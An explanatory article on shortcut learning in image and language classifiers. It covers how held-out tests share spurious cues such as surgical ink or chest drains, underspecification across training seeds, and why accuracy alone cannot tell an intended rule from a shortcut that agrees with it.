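# Detecting shortcut reliance when every evaluation set shares the shortcut

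## Shortcuts, held-out tests and the case where both share a cue

In machine learning, a shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the collected data, although the task is not meant to depend on it. The intended feature is the property the task's designers want the model to use. Developers normally look for failures by testing a model on examples it has not seen. If those examples carry the same cue, a model that relies on the shortcut can score well in testing and then fail in use when the cue no longer predicts the answer. A shared shortcut is a cue that predicts the answer in the training data and in every available evaluation set.

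Surgical ink is a well-documented example of a shortcut. Doctors mark suspicious skin lesions with a violet pen, and the marks end up in the photographs from which software learns to recognise melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) reports a test of a neural network trained on more than 120,000 images and already approved in Europe as a medical device. The researchers photographed the same 130 lesions, 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas, with and without ink. The network correctly cleared 84.1% of the harmless moles in the clean photographs but 45.8% in the inked ones, which raised the number of false alarms from 17 to 58. Because the moles were the same, the difference came from the ink. It is less certain why the network treated ink as a sign of cancer. The researchers suggest that ink may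 have appeared mostly beside melanomas in the training images.

### How a random test split inherits the cue

Software of this kind is a classifier, a program that assigns an input, here a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. Developers collect examples, each with a label giving its correct class, and adjust the model's parameters to minimise its average loss on them. The loss is a number that grows as the model's answers get worse. The literature calls this ordinary form of training empirical risk minimisation (ERM). The loss depends only on the answers, so a model that relies on the ink and a model that relies on the lesion have the same loss whenever their answers agree.

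To check that a model has not simply memorised its examples, developers set aside a random part of the collection before training and measure the model's accuracy on it, called the held-out accuracy. Because this part is chosen at random, it shares any pattern that runs through the whole collection. If 80 of every 100 melanoma photographs in the collection show ink, roughly 80 of every 100 in the held-out part will too. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, observe that this often happens in both the validation split, which developers use to choose between models, and the final test split. A model that relies on the ink therefore keeps a high score at both stages.

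A doctor who marks a lesion in ink may know things that the photograph does not show, such as the patient's history. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) point out in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that the model with the best possible held-out accuracy would then have to use the ink. In the clinic, though, the ink would not be there yet, because the model is supposed to help make the judgement that the ink records.

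Chest X-rays have a similar problem. Doctors treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) with a chest drain, a thin tube that shows up on later X-rays. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a model trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest films. Its overall area under the ROC curve (AUC) for collapsed lungs was 0.87, close to the published result. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A radiologist reviewing the model's mistakes noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain. The radiologist then labelled the test images for drains, and the AUC was 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

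Drains appeared in 80% of the collapsed-lung test images, so the overall figure mostly measured performance on patients whom doctors had already treated, rather than on the untreated patients, who are the ones in danger. The gap alone does not prove that the model was using the drain, since untreated cases might also be harder to see. Later work makes that explanation more likely. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports that, in two separate datasets, models trained for the same task gave higher probabilities of collapsed lung to images with drains, including among patients whose lungs had not collapsed.

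In the X-ray case, the test set contained evidence of the shortcut, but someone had to label it. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a toy problem with no such evidence in the test set. The researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Every star was at the top right or bottom left of its picture, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: look at the shape, look at the position, or count the white pixels, because the moons were smaller. All three work on any test that uses pictures made the same way. The network had learned to use position, which became clear only when the researchers moved the shapes and its accuracy fell to chance.

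### Groups, counterexamples and the Waterbirds table

Researchers usually study shortcuts on datasets where they know the cue in advance. The standard one is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to say whether the bird is a waterbird (a gull or a puffin, say) or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds have water behind them and 95% of landbirds have land. The bird is the intended feature and the background is the shortcut. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, list the number of training images of each kind:

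| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

Each cell of the table is a group, a combination of class and cue. A group label is an annotation of an image's group. The 184 landbirds on water and the 56 waterbirds on land are counterexamples, which are inputs where the shortcut points to the wrong label. Other papers call them minority or bias-conflicting examples.

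The table shows how little a shortcut can cost. A rule that ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" whenever it sees water is right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95%, and would score about the same on a random held-out part. It is also wrong on every single counterexample. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst:

$$\text{worst-group accuracy}(f) = \min_{g} \Pr\left[f(x) = y \mid (x,y) \text{ belongs to group } g\right]$$

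Here f is the model, x an input and y its correct label. The background rule has a worst-group accuracy of zero.

Real networks usually fall between the two rules. With ordinary training, Sagawa and colleagues' network had an average accuracy of 97.3%, but only 60.0% on its worst group. The average obscures this failure because small groups contribute little to it. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training images, so a model could get all of them wrong and lose only 1.2 points of average accuracy.

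Sagawa and colleagues balanced the Waterbirds validation and test sets so that each type of bird appears equally often on land and on water. A classifier that used only the background would get only half of those images right, so the published evaluation sets do not share the training set's shortcut. The researchers could balance the sets because they made the images themselves. They add that in a typical application the validation set might be a random sample of the skewed training data.

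Three other datasets come up repeatedly in this research:

- CelebA: photographs of celebrities, in which the task is to recognise blond hair and the cue is gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men.
- MultiNLI: pairs of sentences, in which the task is to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The cue is a negation word such as "never" or "nothing", which crowdworkers often used when they wrote contradictions.
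- Bias in Bios: short online biographies labelled by profession and gender, in which the task is to name the profession and the cue is gender.

### Labelled, unmarked and missing counterexamples

Papers on shortcuts use much the same terms for three different situations, and a method that works in one may lack the information it needs in another.

In the easiest situation, the developers know what the cue is and where it fails, the training data contain counterexamples, and every image has a group label. Sagawa and colleagues used group labels in group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss. On Waterbirds, it reached a worst-group accuracy of between 76.9% and 86.0%, compared with 60.0% for ordinary training. The higher figures came when the researchers also kept the network from fitting its training images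 perfectly. The method requires someone to identify the cue in advance and annotate every training example.

More often, the counterexamples exist but nobody has labeled them, as with the chest X-rays before the radiologist reviewed them. Most methods for dealing with shortcuts were developed for this case, and they look for the counterexamples indirectly, such as through the errors of a weak model. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) uses this approach to train without group labels. It still uses group labels on a small validation set to choose its settings, so "without group labels" in this literature often means without them in the training set. *ExMap* (Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer, 2024) drops the validation labels as well and tries to infer the groups from heatmaps of the pixels behind each prediction.

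Researchers are still working on the case where the data contain counterexamples to a shortcut but do not label them. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) concerns cues that nobody has identified in advance, but its setting allows one class's cue to appear in a minority of another class's examples. *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (2026) likewise assumes that the training data do not record each example's group.

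The remaining case is complete correlation, in which the shared shortcut has no counterexamples. Removing the 240 counterexamples from Waterbirds leaves 4,555 images. The bird rule and the background rule both get every one of them right, and both would get every image right in a test set drawn from the same reduced collection. Two cells of the table are now empty, so worst-group accuracy on them is undefined. Group labels and extra weight on rare examples do not help, because those cells contain no images to label or weight. D'Amour and colleagues use the term underspecification for the broader condition in which one training procedure can return many models that are equally accurate on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere.

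In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) directly study complete correlation, which they create by keeping only the majority groups of existing datasets. In their running example, every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, so a classifier that uses the animal and one that uses the ground would both be perfect on the collection. A single labelled photograph of a cow in a desert would show which classifier uses the animal, but the collection has none, so that information has to come from outside it.

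Models trained on data where a cue always matches the label tend to fail badly when it doesn't. *BiasEdit* (2026) includes experiments on training sets with no counterexamples. The existing methods it tested were very accurate on test images where the cue matched the label, but often did worse than random guessing on the others, as expected of models that follow a misleading cue. This failure was visible only because the test set included counterexamples. A developer whose evaluation sets all share the shortcut would see only the high accuracy.

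Real data can also fall partway between these situations. In one collection of skin-lesion photographs, coloured patches appear beside some harmless lesions but never beside malignant ones. The collection therefore has no counterexamples to the rule "a patch means harmless", although harmless lesions without a patch are counterexamples to the reverse rule, "no patch means malignant". *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) created the missing group by adding patches to 60 malignant images for validation and 479 for testing. Having only a few counterexamples can be nearly as much of a problem as having none. Delzer and Bender found that a validation set with very few of them was unreliable for choosing models and settings.

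This distinction matters when interpreting any method's results. LaBonte and colleagues note that some methods designed for complete correlation do worse than others when a few counterexamples are available. And if a method works by finding unmarked counterexamples, its success with them is no evidence that it would succeed without any.

### Other names for the same problem

Several research communities have worked on shortcuts under different names, often without citing one another. One of these names, the "Clever Hans effect", comes from a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to the body language of the people around it. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) applied the name to an image classifier that recognised horses largely by a source tag in the corner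 of the picture. About a fifth of the horse photographs in a standard benchmark carried the tag, and the flaw had gone unnoticed. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from car to horse.

"Spurious correlation" refers to the pattern in the data, whether or not a model uses it. "Confounder" is often a loose synonym for the cue, but in causal analysis it means a common cause that makes two things occur together. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recommends using the word only in that stricter sense. It also separates correlations that exist in the world from those that data collection creates. Waterbirds do spend more time near water, whereas a photographer's tag has no real connection to horses. Larger samples collected in a better way might remove the tag's correlation with horses,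 but waterbirds would still appear more often near water.

Definitions of spurious correlation seem to differ on whether a perfect correlation can count as spurious, which matters directly for shared shortcuts. In *The Clever Hans Mirage*, Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024) base their definition on a one-to-many mapping between labels and cues, and illustrate it with a cue that appears in two classes. Under complete correlation each cue appears in only one class, so their definition seems to exclude that case. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* says that a perfect correlation can still be spurious, because whether it is spurious depends on the task, not on the strength of the pattern.

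## Why accuracy cannot tell two agreeing rules apart

Once the 240 counterexamples are removed from Waterbirds, the bird rule and the background rule give the same answer for every remaining image. Any score computed only from a model's answers and the correct labels, such as accuracy, false-alarm rate or subgroup accuracy, is therefore the same for both rules. A larger test set from the same source does not help, because the two rules agree on the new images too.

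Models that agree on most items are almost as hard to separate. Their accuracies can differ only through the items on which their answers differ, so for two models f and g

$$|\text{acc}(f)-\text{acc}(g)| \le \Pr[f(x)\neq g(x)].$$

If the two bird classifiers disagree on one image in a thousand, their accuracies are within 0.1 percentage points of each other.

### The set of near-optimal models

A developer who picks a type of network has in effect picked a huge collection of possible models, one for each setting of the parameters. Lee and colleagues write F for this collection and define the ε-optimal set as

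$$\mathcal{F}^{\varepsilon} = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : \mathcal{L}_p(f) \le \varepsilon \}.$$

Here L_p(f) is the average loss of f over the distribution p the data come from, and ε is a small number. Under complete correlation, the bird rule and the background rule both belong to the set even when ε = 0.

Held-out data cannot rank the models in the set, because held-out loss estimates L_p(f), which is tiny for all of them. Any ranking it produced would mostly reflect chance. If the loss counts mistakes, each model is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the inputs, so any two models disagree on at most a fraction 2ε.

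D'Amour and colleagues use a slightly looser set: all models whose loss is close to the best the training procedure can reach. This version also covers tasks with noisy labels, where the best model might be only 90% accurate. Two such models could make their mistakes on different items, and so disagree on as much as 20% of the held-out data. Their accuracies would still be equal, although comparing their answers item by item would reveal the disagreement.

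This is the general problem of underspecification, which D'Amour and colleagues compare to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than equations. For example, both (3, 7) and (5, 5) solve a + b = 10, and solving the equation more carefully does not show which solution is wanted. Similarly, a procedure that selects a rule only by its held-out performance may return any rule in the set, even when one of them uses the intended feature.

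### A test with 10,000 items

Suppose the intended rule gets every item in a test set right, and a pure shortcut rule is wrong on exactly the counterexamples. If the share of counterexamples is m, the shortcut rule's accuracy is 1 − m.

| Share of counterexamples (m) | Shortcut rule's errors | Shortcut rule's accuracy | Intended rule's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 95% | 100% |
| 1% | 100 | 99% | 100% |
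| 0.1% | 10 | 99.9% | 100% |
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

Suppose that a share q of the cases in actual use are counterexamples. The shortcut rule's accuracy in use is then 1 − q. At q = 50% it is right half the time, whichever row of the table describes the test. Because q does not depend on m, a shortcut rule with a perfect test score at m = 0 can have any accuracy in use from 0% to 100%.

Accuracy can favor the shortcut even in the 0.1% row. A real model that uses the intended feature will misread some inputs, perhaps because a photograph is blurred. If it misreads 0.5% of them, it makes 50 errors to the shortcut rule's 10, so a developer who chooses the model with the higher score will choose the one that uses the shortcut. The same happens whenever counterexamples are rarer than the intended model's mistakes.

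Noise in the labels can make the gap much larger. Suppose the intended feature matches the recorded label 95% of the time and the cue always matches it. The intended rule then scores 9,500 out of 10,000 and the shortcut rule scores 10,000. Training, model selection and public leaderboards all reward the higher score, so they all encourage reliance on the shortcut. Collecting more data from the same source only makes the difference more statistically certain.

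Researchers built a standard dataset, Colored MNIST, to have this property. Its images show handwritten digits in two classes, with a quarter of the labels flipped at random. Each digit also has a colour, which matches the recorded label more often than the digit's shape does. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) used a version in which shape matches the label 75% of the time and colour 85%. A model trained in the ordinary way reached 86.4% accuracy on the training data but only 14.5% on a test set where colour matched the label 10% of the time. A model that could use only shape scored 75.2% on the training data and 72.1% on the test set.

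### Structural conflict and underspecification

D'Amour and colleagues treat the noisy case and the tie as two kinds of failure. They call the noisy case a structural conflict, in which a model that uses only the intended feature cannot reach the best held-out accuracy because the cue carries extra information about the recorded labels. When the problem is underspecified, as in the tie, such a model can reach the best accuracy, but so can other models. D'Amour and colleagues describe the tie as lacking positivity, the requirement in causal inference that every relevant combination of variables has some chance of appearing in the data. The reduced Waterbirds collection fails this requirement because waterbirds on land cannot appear in it. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) uses the term "perfect spurious correlation" for data that is missing whole groups in this way.

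Removing a structural conflict lowers held-out accuracy, and a developer has to be willing to accept that. When the problem is underspecification, adding constraints to the model need not lower accuracy. In a preliminary example from D'Amour and colleagues, a model that predicts kidney injury in hospital patients kept its held-out performance when they retrained it without the time of day. They also expect repeated training runs to produce the same defect when the cause is structural conflict, but varied defects when it is underspecification.

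The same cue can cause either failure. Surgical ink creates a structural conflict if the doctor who drew it used information that the photograph lacks. If the lesion's appearance were enough to settle every diagnosis, the ink would be a second way to reach the same answer, and the problem would be underspecified. A high held-out score does not show which case applies.

Models with better held-out accuracy usually also have better accuracy elsewhere, which is an empirical objection to this argument. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found a strong correlation between the two across a wide range of models and changes of setting, including satellite images and wildlife photographs, although it was weaker in some cases, such as tissue samples. Later work suggests that the choice of tests explains much of this pattern. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy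 on the Line Misspecified?* argues that many popular benchmarks do not include the changes in shortcuts that would hurt a model. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* identifies coherent subsets of examples within such benchmarks where the correlation does not hold.

The correlation between held-out accuracy and accuracy after a shift can even reverse. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 models on satellite images in which the region was a cue to the label, and added noise to the labels. Among models that fitted the noisy training labels perfectly, those with higher held-out accuracy did worse on the shifted test set. Without the noise, the usual positive correlation returned, so the shortcut alone was not enough to reverse it in these experiments. The correlation also stayed positive,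 though weaker, when training stopped before the models had fitted every noisy label. In a simpler simulation, larger noisy datasets raised held-out accuracy and lowered accuracy after the shift.

### What a search for counterexamples establishes

A developer who suspects a cue can look through the data for counterexamples. If a share p of the items in a source are counterexamples, a random sample of n items contains none with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Missing data as data* states that if an event does not occur in n reports, a 95% confidence interval for its rate runs from 0 to 3/n. Finding no counterexamples in 1,000 random items therefore gives an upper bound of about 0.3% on their share. Lowering that bound to 0.01% would take 30,000 items with no counterexamples.

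The bound is weaker for melanomas, the class that matters most. If only 50 of the 1,000 photographs show melanomas and all 50 have ink, as many as 6% of the melanomas in the source could still be unmarked. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review on drug safety, notes that the rule applies to subgroups in this way.

The reviewer must also be able to recognise a counterexample. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* discusses the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and advises asking how thorough the methods for detecting them were. This is a severe limit for shortcuts, because a person who checks 1,000 photographs for ink learns nothing about rulers, lighting or the make of camera. The result also applies only to the source that supplied the sample, so it bounds m but not q, on which the damage depends.

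Testing a model on a few counterexamples also leaves much uncertain. A model that gets ten out of ten right is clearly not following the pure shortcut rule, but by the same calculation, its error rate on counterexamples could still be as high as 26%.

### Two impossibility results

Unlabelled inputs from the place of use are often easy to collect, but in general they are not enough to estimate a model's accuracy there. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, even for a developer who knows the labelled source distribution and the inputs in the new setting perfectly. If nothing restricts the classifier, its accuracy can be worked out only when the assumptions about the change of setting leave a single possibility for how labels depend on inputs there.

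Suppose two possibilities remain, and they give different chances of the label 1 for some of the new inputs. Take a classifier that answers 0 on those inputs where the first possibility makes 1 more likely than the second does, and 1 where it makes 1 less likely. Its error rate is higher under the first possibility. The available data are the same under both, so any estimate of that rate must be wrong for at least one.

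Suppose the two rules for classifying birds disagree on 4,000 of 10,000 unlabelled photographs from the new setting. The background rule is 60% accurate on the 10,000 photographs if the correct label depends on the bird, and 100% accurate if it depends on the background. Even without labels, at least one of the rules must make 2,000 or more errors, because with two classes exactly one of them is right about each disputed photograph. The purpose of the task, not the data, establishes that the label should depend on the bird.

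Two common assumptions make it possible to estimate accuracy in a new setting. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but labels depend on inputs as before and every kind of input in the new setting also occurs in the source. A developer can then reweight the source examples to match the new mix. Under label shift, only the class proportions change, and the images within each class look as they did in the source. If bird type and background are completely correlated in the source, both assumptions fail once waterbirds on land appear, because the source has no such images to reweight and waterbirds no longer look as they did.

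Garg and colleagues also proposed a practical method, Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC). It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of held-out examples below it equals the model's held-out error, then estimates the error in the new setting as the share of new inputs below that threshold. Its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods across many datasets, though the researchers acknowledge that it must fail on some shifts. They prove that it works in a toy problem with a shortcut, but the number of source examples the proof requires is proportional to 1/(1 − p)², where p is the share in which the cue matches the label, so it grows without limit as p approaches 1. ATC can fail under complete correlation because a rule that uses only the background makes no held-out errors, which puts the threshold below all of its confidence values. The rule would be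 as confident about a waterbird on land as about any other picture of land, so ATC would estimate its error as near zero.

The result in Lin and colleagues' paper is about finding the right feature. Many methods rely on data from several environments, meaning distinct sources or conditions such as different hospitals or years. They look for a feature whose relation to the label stays the same in all of them. Lin and colleagues asked whether this could work if someone had pooled the data and lost the record of which example came from where. They answered with two ways of generating coloured digits:

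| | Shape matches label: source 1 | Source 2 | Pooled | Colour matches label: source 1 | Source 2 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape is stable | 75% | 75% | 75% | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| Colour is stable | 80% | 70% | 75% | 85% | 85% | 85% |

Every combination of shape, colour and label has the same frequency in the pooled data in both cases, so a method that sees only the pooled examples will choose the same feature in both cases and be wrong in one. Their general theorem extends this to essentially any pooled distribution that includes a shortcut, as long as the method has only inputs and labels and makes no further assumptions about how the data arose.

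They then tested real methods on both versions, each time with the unstable feature mostly reversed in the test set. Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL), which guesses the environments from a first model's behaviour, scored 67.2% when shape was stable and 17.8% when colour was. Ordinary training did the opposite, scoring 14.5% and 80.1%. Invariant risk minimisation, which received the true environments, scored 66.4% and 84.7%.

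These pooled data contain plenty of digits whose shape and colour indicate different labels, so the impossibility does not depend on shape and colour being perfectly correlated. Whether such a digit is a counterexample depends on which feature is intended, and the examples alone do not determine which one is. Lin and colleagues define the right feature as the direct cause of the label, but a designer may just want a program that reads digits and can rule out colour for that reason.

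They also worked out when side information, such as the time or place of collection, can replace the missing record. Once the right features are known, the side information must add nothing further about the label. It must also allow some division ρ(Z) of the data under which each shortcut's relation to the label changes:

$$H(Y\mid X_s) - H(Y\mid X_s, \rho(Z)) \ge C > 0.$$

H is the uncertainty about the label Y that remains after seeing the listed information, X_s is a shortcut feature, and Z is the side information. In a CelebA test of smile detection with gender as the cue, using seven other annotations as side information raised the worst test accuracy from 47.6% to 67.3%. But a shared shortcut with no counterexamples fails the condition, because the cue already determines the label, so H(Y | X_s) is zero and no division of the data can reduce it. Even perfect records of the environments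 do not help if the cue predicts the label perfectly in all of them.

### Information that can break the tie

Five main kinds of information can separate the two rules, and each has its own requirements:

- Labelled counterexamples: these are the most direct evidence, like the photograph of a cow in a desert. Many training methods need them too. Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023), in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, tested such methods on photographs of a robot arm holding coloured objects, where the task was to name the shape and some combinations of shape and colour were missing from training. The existing methods did no better than ordinary training.

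- Unlabelled target data: a developer can use them to find inputs on which candidate models disagree, and then pay for labels only there. Using them without labels is riskier. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) notes that classical methods, which make the inputs from two settings look alike to the model, often end up matching the background, gender or colour instead of the intended feature.

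- The power to edit inputs: a counterfactual edit changes the suspected cue and leaves the correct label as it was, like adding ink to a photograph of a harmless mole. It produces a labelled counterexample without any new data collection, but someone has to suspect the cue first and be able to change it without changing anything else that matters.

- Access to internals: two models can give the same answers for different reasons, and those reasons may be visible inside them. Lee and colleagues trained two classifiers on images that joined a handwritten digit to a picture of a car or truck, with the digit always matching the vehicle. On a single training image, heatmaps showed one classifier relying on the digit and the other on the vehicle. Choosing between them still required knowing that the vehicle was the intended feature.

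- Prior assumptions about the task: *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) uses a causal diagram that records which parts of the data-generating process may differ between settings, and searches for the classifier with the best worst case under that diagram. Other methods leave their assumptions implicit. Lin and colleagues point out that several of them expect a first model trained in the ordinary way to rely mainly on the shortcut. Where that expectation is wrong, the method can discard the intended feature and keep the shortcut.

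## What repeated training runs reveal and which rule training tends to pick

When several rules fit the data equally well, ordinary training still returns a single model, and which one it returns depends partly on chance. A network's parameters start at random values, and training goes through the examples in random order. A number called the seed controls both, so a developer who changes only the seed gets a second model from the same data, code and settings.

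D'Amour and colleagues use a standard epidemic model to show why the starting point matters. Infections initially grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious, so early case counts can determine only that difference. β = 0.3 with D = 10 gives growth of 0.2 a day, and so does β = 0.7 with D = 2. But the first pair of values gives a peak of about 30% of the population infected at once, and the second gives a peak under 5%. A program that fits the model to early counts may end at either pair, depending on where its search began.

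### Retraining with a new seed

D'Amour and colleagues tested real systems for the same problem. They trained each one several times, usually changing only the seed, and confirmed that the models had nearly equal held-out scores. They then ran stress tests, which use inputs chosen or built to check one specific behaviour. If the stress-test scores varied much more than the held-out scores, they checked whether the held-out scores predicted this variation and whether random errors alone could explain its size.

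For images, the researchers used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained a common network, ResNet-50, from scratch 50 times. They also took a larger network, BiT, already trained on 300 million other images, and fine-tuned it (trained it further on examples of a particular task) 30 times. The stress tests used ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, and distorted copies of the ImageNet test photographs. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

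| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, held-out | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Two ResNet-50 runs at opposite ends of the usual range would differ in accuracy by less than half a percentage point on the held-out photographs and by almost ten points on the pixelated ones. Held-out accuracy poorly predicted which run would be most accurate under a given distortion.

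The medical imaging studies were smaller, with ten models each. One system detected diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. Its runs differed more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the ordinary test set, and a statistical test suggested that the smaller number of images did not explain the difference. Two runs whose predicted probabilities were about equally reliable on the familiar cameras behaved differently on the new one. The other system identified skin conditions, and its accuracy varied more across runs within some skin types than overall. The variation looked larger than chance would produce for only one skin type, and the researchers call that result exploratory.

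The health-record study covered 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Its models predicted acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. Doctors diagnose this condition from a blood test. Most patients have the test in a routine morning round, but those who need closer monitoring also have it at other times. The time of a test is therefore a cue to how worried the staff are. The researchers trained 15 models, five seeds for each of three network types, then shifted the recorded times and removed blood tests not needed for the diagnosis.

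The average scores fell and spread out somewhat, though much of the spread was between network types. Individual decisions give clearer evidence. In one comparison, records from the early morning were moved to the evening, and two models that differed only in their seed withdrew 1,700 and 1,663 warnings, with only 646 in common. Removing the time from the records does not fully solve the problem, because other entries carry the same information. After retraining a model without the time, the researchers could still recover the time of day from its internal state with 85% accuracy.

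The language experiments used BERT, a language model from 2018, trained from scratch five times, with each version fine-tuned 20 times per task. One task was to rate how similar two sentences are. The stress test checked, for a range of jobs, whether a model rated a sentence such as "a doctor is walking" as closer to a sentence about a man or to one about a woman. Across the 100 runs, the correlation between a model's ratings and the actual share of women in each job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. The correlation between the models' ratings and human similarity ratings, the usual measure of success, stayed between 0.87 and 0.90. A model could therefore do the task well without relying heavily on gender. In a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, fine-tuned models that came from the same original training run tended to have similar gender associations.

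### One hundred BERT models

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned one published version of BERT 100 times on MultiNLI, the collection of sentence pairs. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting values of the final classifying layer. Accuracy on 9,815 held-out pairs ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and on average two models gave the same answer on 93.1% of the pairs.

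The researchers then used HANS, a test set built around three shortcuts for deciding that one sentence follows from another. The table shows accuracy on the pairs where each shortcut gives the wrong answer. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Shortcut: answer "follows" if the second sentence is | Example where it fails | Lowest run | Highest run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| made of words from the first | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 5% | 55% | 28% |
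| an unbroken stretch of the first | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 1% | 14% | 5% |
| a complete grammatical unit of the first | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 3% | 24% | 13% |

The variation was greatest within the first row. When the second sentence only swapped the subject and object, as in "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. When the first sentence was passive, as in the table's example, no run got more than 4% right.

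Later work offers a geometric explanation for the variation. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a finding that the runs that did well on word-overlap pairs and those that failed occupy separate basins, which are regions of low-loss parameter settings separated by settings with higher loss. If the finding holds, more training on the same data would not necessarily turn one kind of model into the other.

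### What a large or small spread means

If runs with equal held-out scores differ widely on a stress test, the data and the training procedure did not determine the behaviour being tested. The worst behaviour was also not needed for a good held-out score, because other runs got the same score without it. But even the best run may not have learned the intended rule. The best BERT run, for example, scored only 55% on the word-overlap pairs, barely better than guessing.

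The comparison also requires a stress test that targets the shortcut. Researchers built HANS because they already suspected the three shortcuts and could write counterexamples to them. A developer whose evaluation sets all share an unknown shortcut has no such test, but can still compare the runs' answers on unlabelled inputs from a new setting. If two runs disagree on some fraction of those inputs, their average error rate is at least half that fraction, as with the two bird rules.

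Pairs of BiT models disagreed on 25.3% of ObjectNet photographs, compared with 9.4% of ImageNet photographs of the same kinds of object. The higher disagreement is a clear warning, and it implies an average error of at least 12.7% on ObjectNet. The actual error was 48%. The models shared many mistakes, which comparing their answers could not reveal.

In the extreme case, every run uses the same shortcut, so their answers agree. One hundred bird classifiers that use only the background would all give the same wrong answer for a photograph of a waterbird on land. The low scores on passive sentences are close to this case.

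A few runs can also miss a rule that training sometimes produces. If one run in ten learns the intended rule, the chance that five runs all miss it is 0.9⁵, or 59%. It takes 29 runs to bring that chance below 5%. If training never produces the intended rule, running more seeds won't reveal it.

Changing the seed covers only a small part of the range of models a training procedure could return. D'Amour and colleagues therefore call it a conservative check, and they also varied other arbitrary choices. In a genetics example, they built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure by choosing different representatives from groups of closely correlated genetic variants. A predictor's performance on British people was only weakly related to its performance on other people (rank correlation 0.135).

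### Simplicity bias

Separate training runs often learn the same shortcut because gradient-based training tends to find simple rules first, which is called simplicity bias. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built artificial datasets to measure this bias. A single cut separates the two classes along some features, while other features place the classes in alternating bands that take several cuts to separate. Shah and colleagues define a feature's simplicity as the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best accuracy possible with that feature alone.

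Their image version, MNIST-CIFAR, has become a standard test for complete correlation, and Lee and colleagues later used the same kind of image. Each image joins a handwritten digit from MNIST to a photograph from CIFAR-10. One class always pairs a zero with a car, and the other always pairs a one with a truck. The 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images contain no counterexamples.

To find out which half of the image a network used, the researchers replaced one half with the same half of a randomly chosen image and left the other alone. They tested four widely used network designs, all of which scored 100% on the ordinary test. Performance fell to chance when the digits were randomised, but the outputs were essentially unchanged when the vehicles were. All four networks had learned to use the digit and ignore the vehicle.

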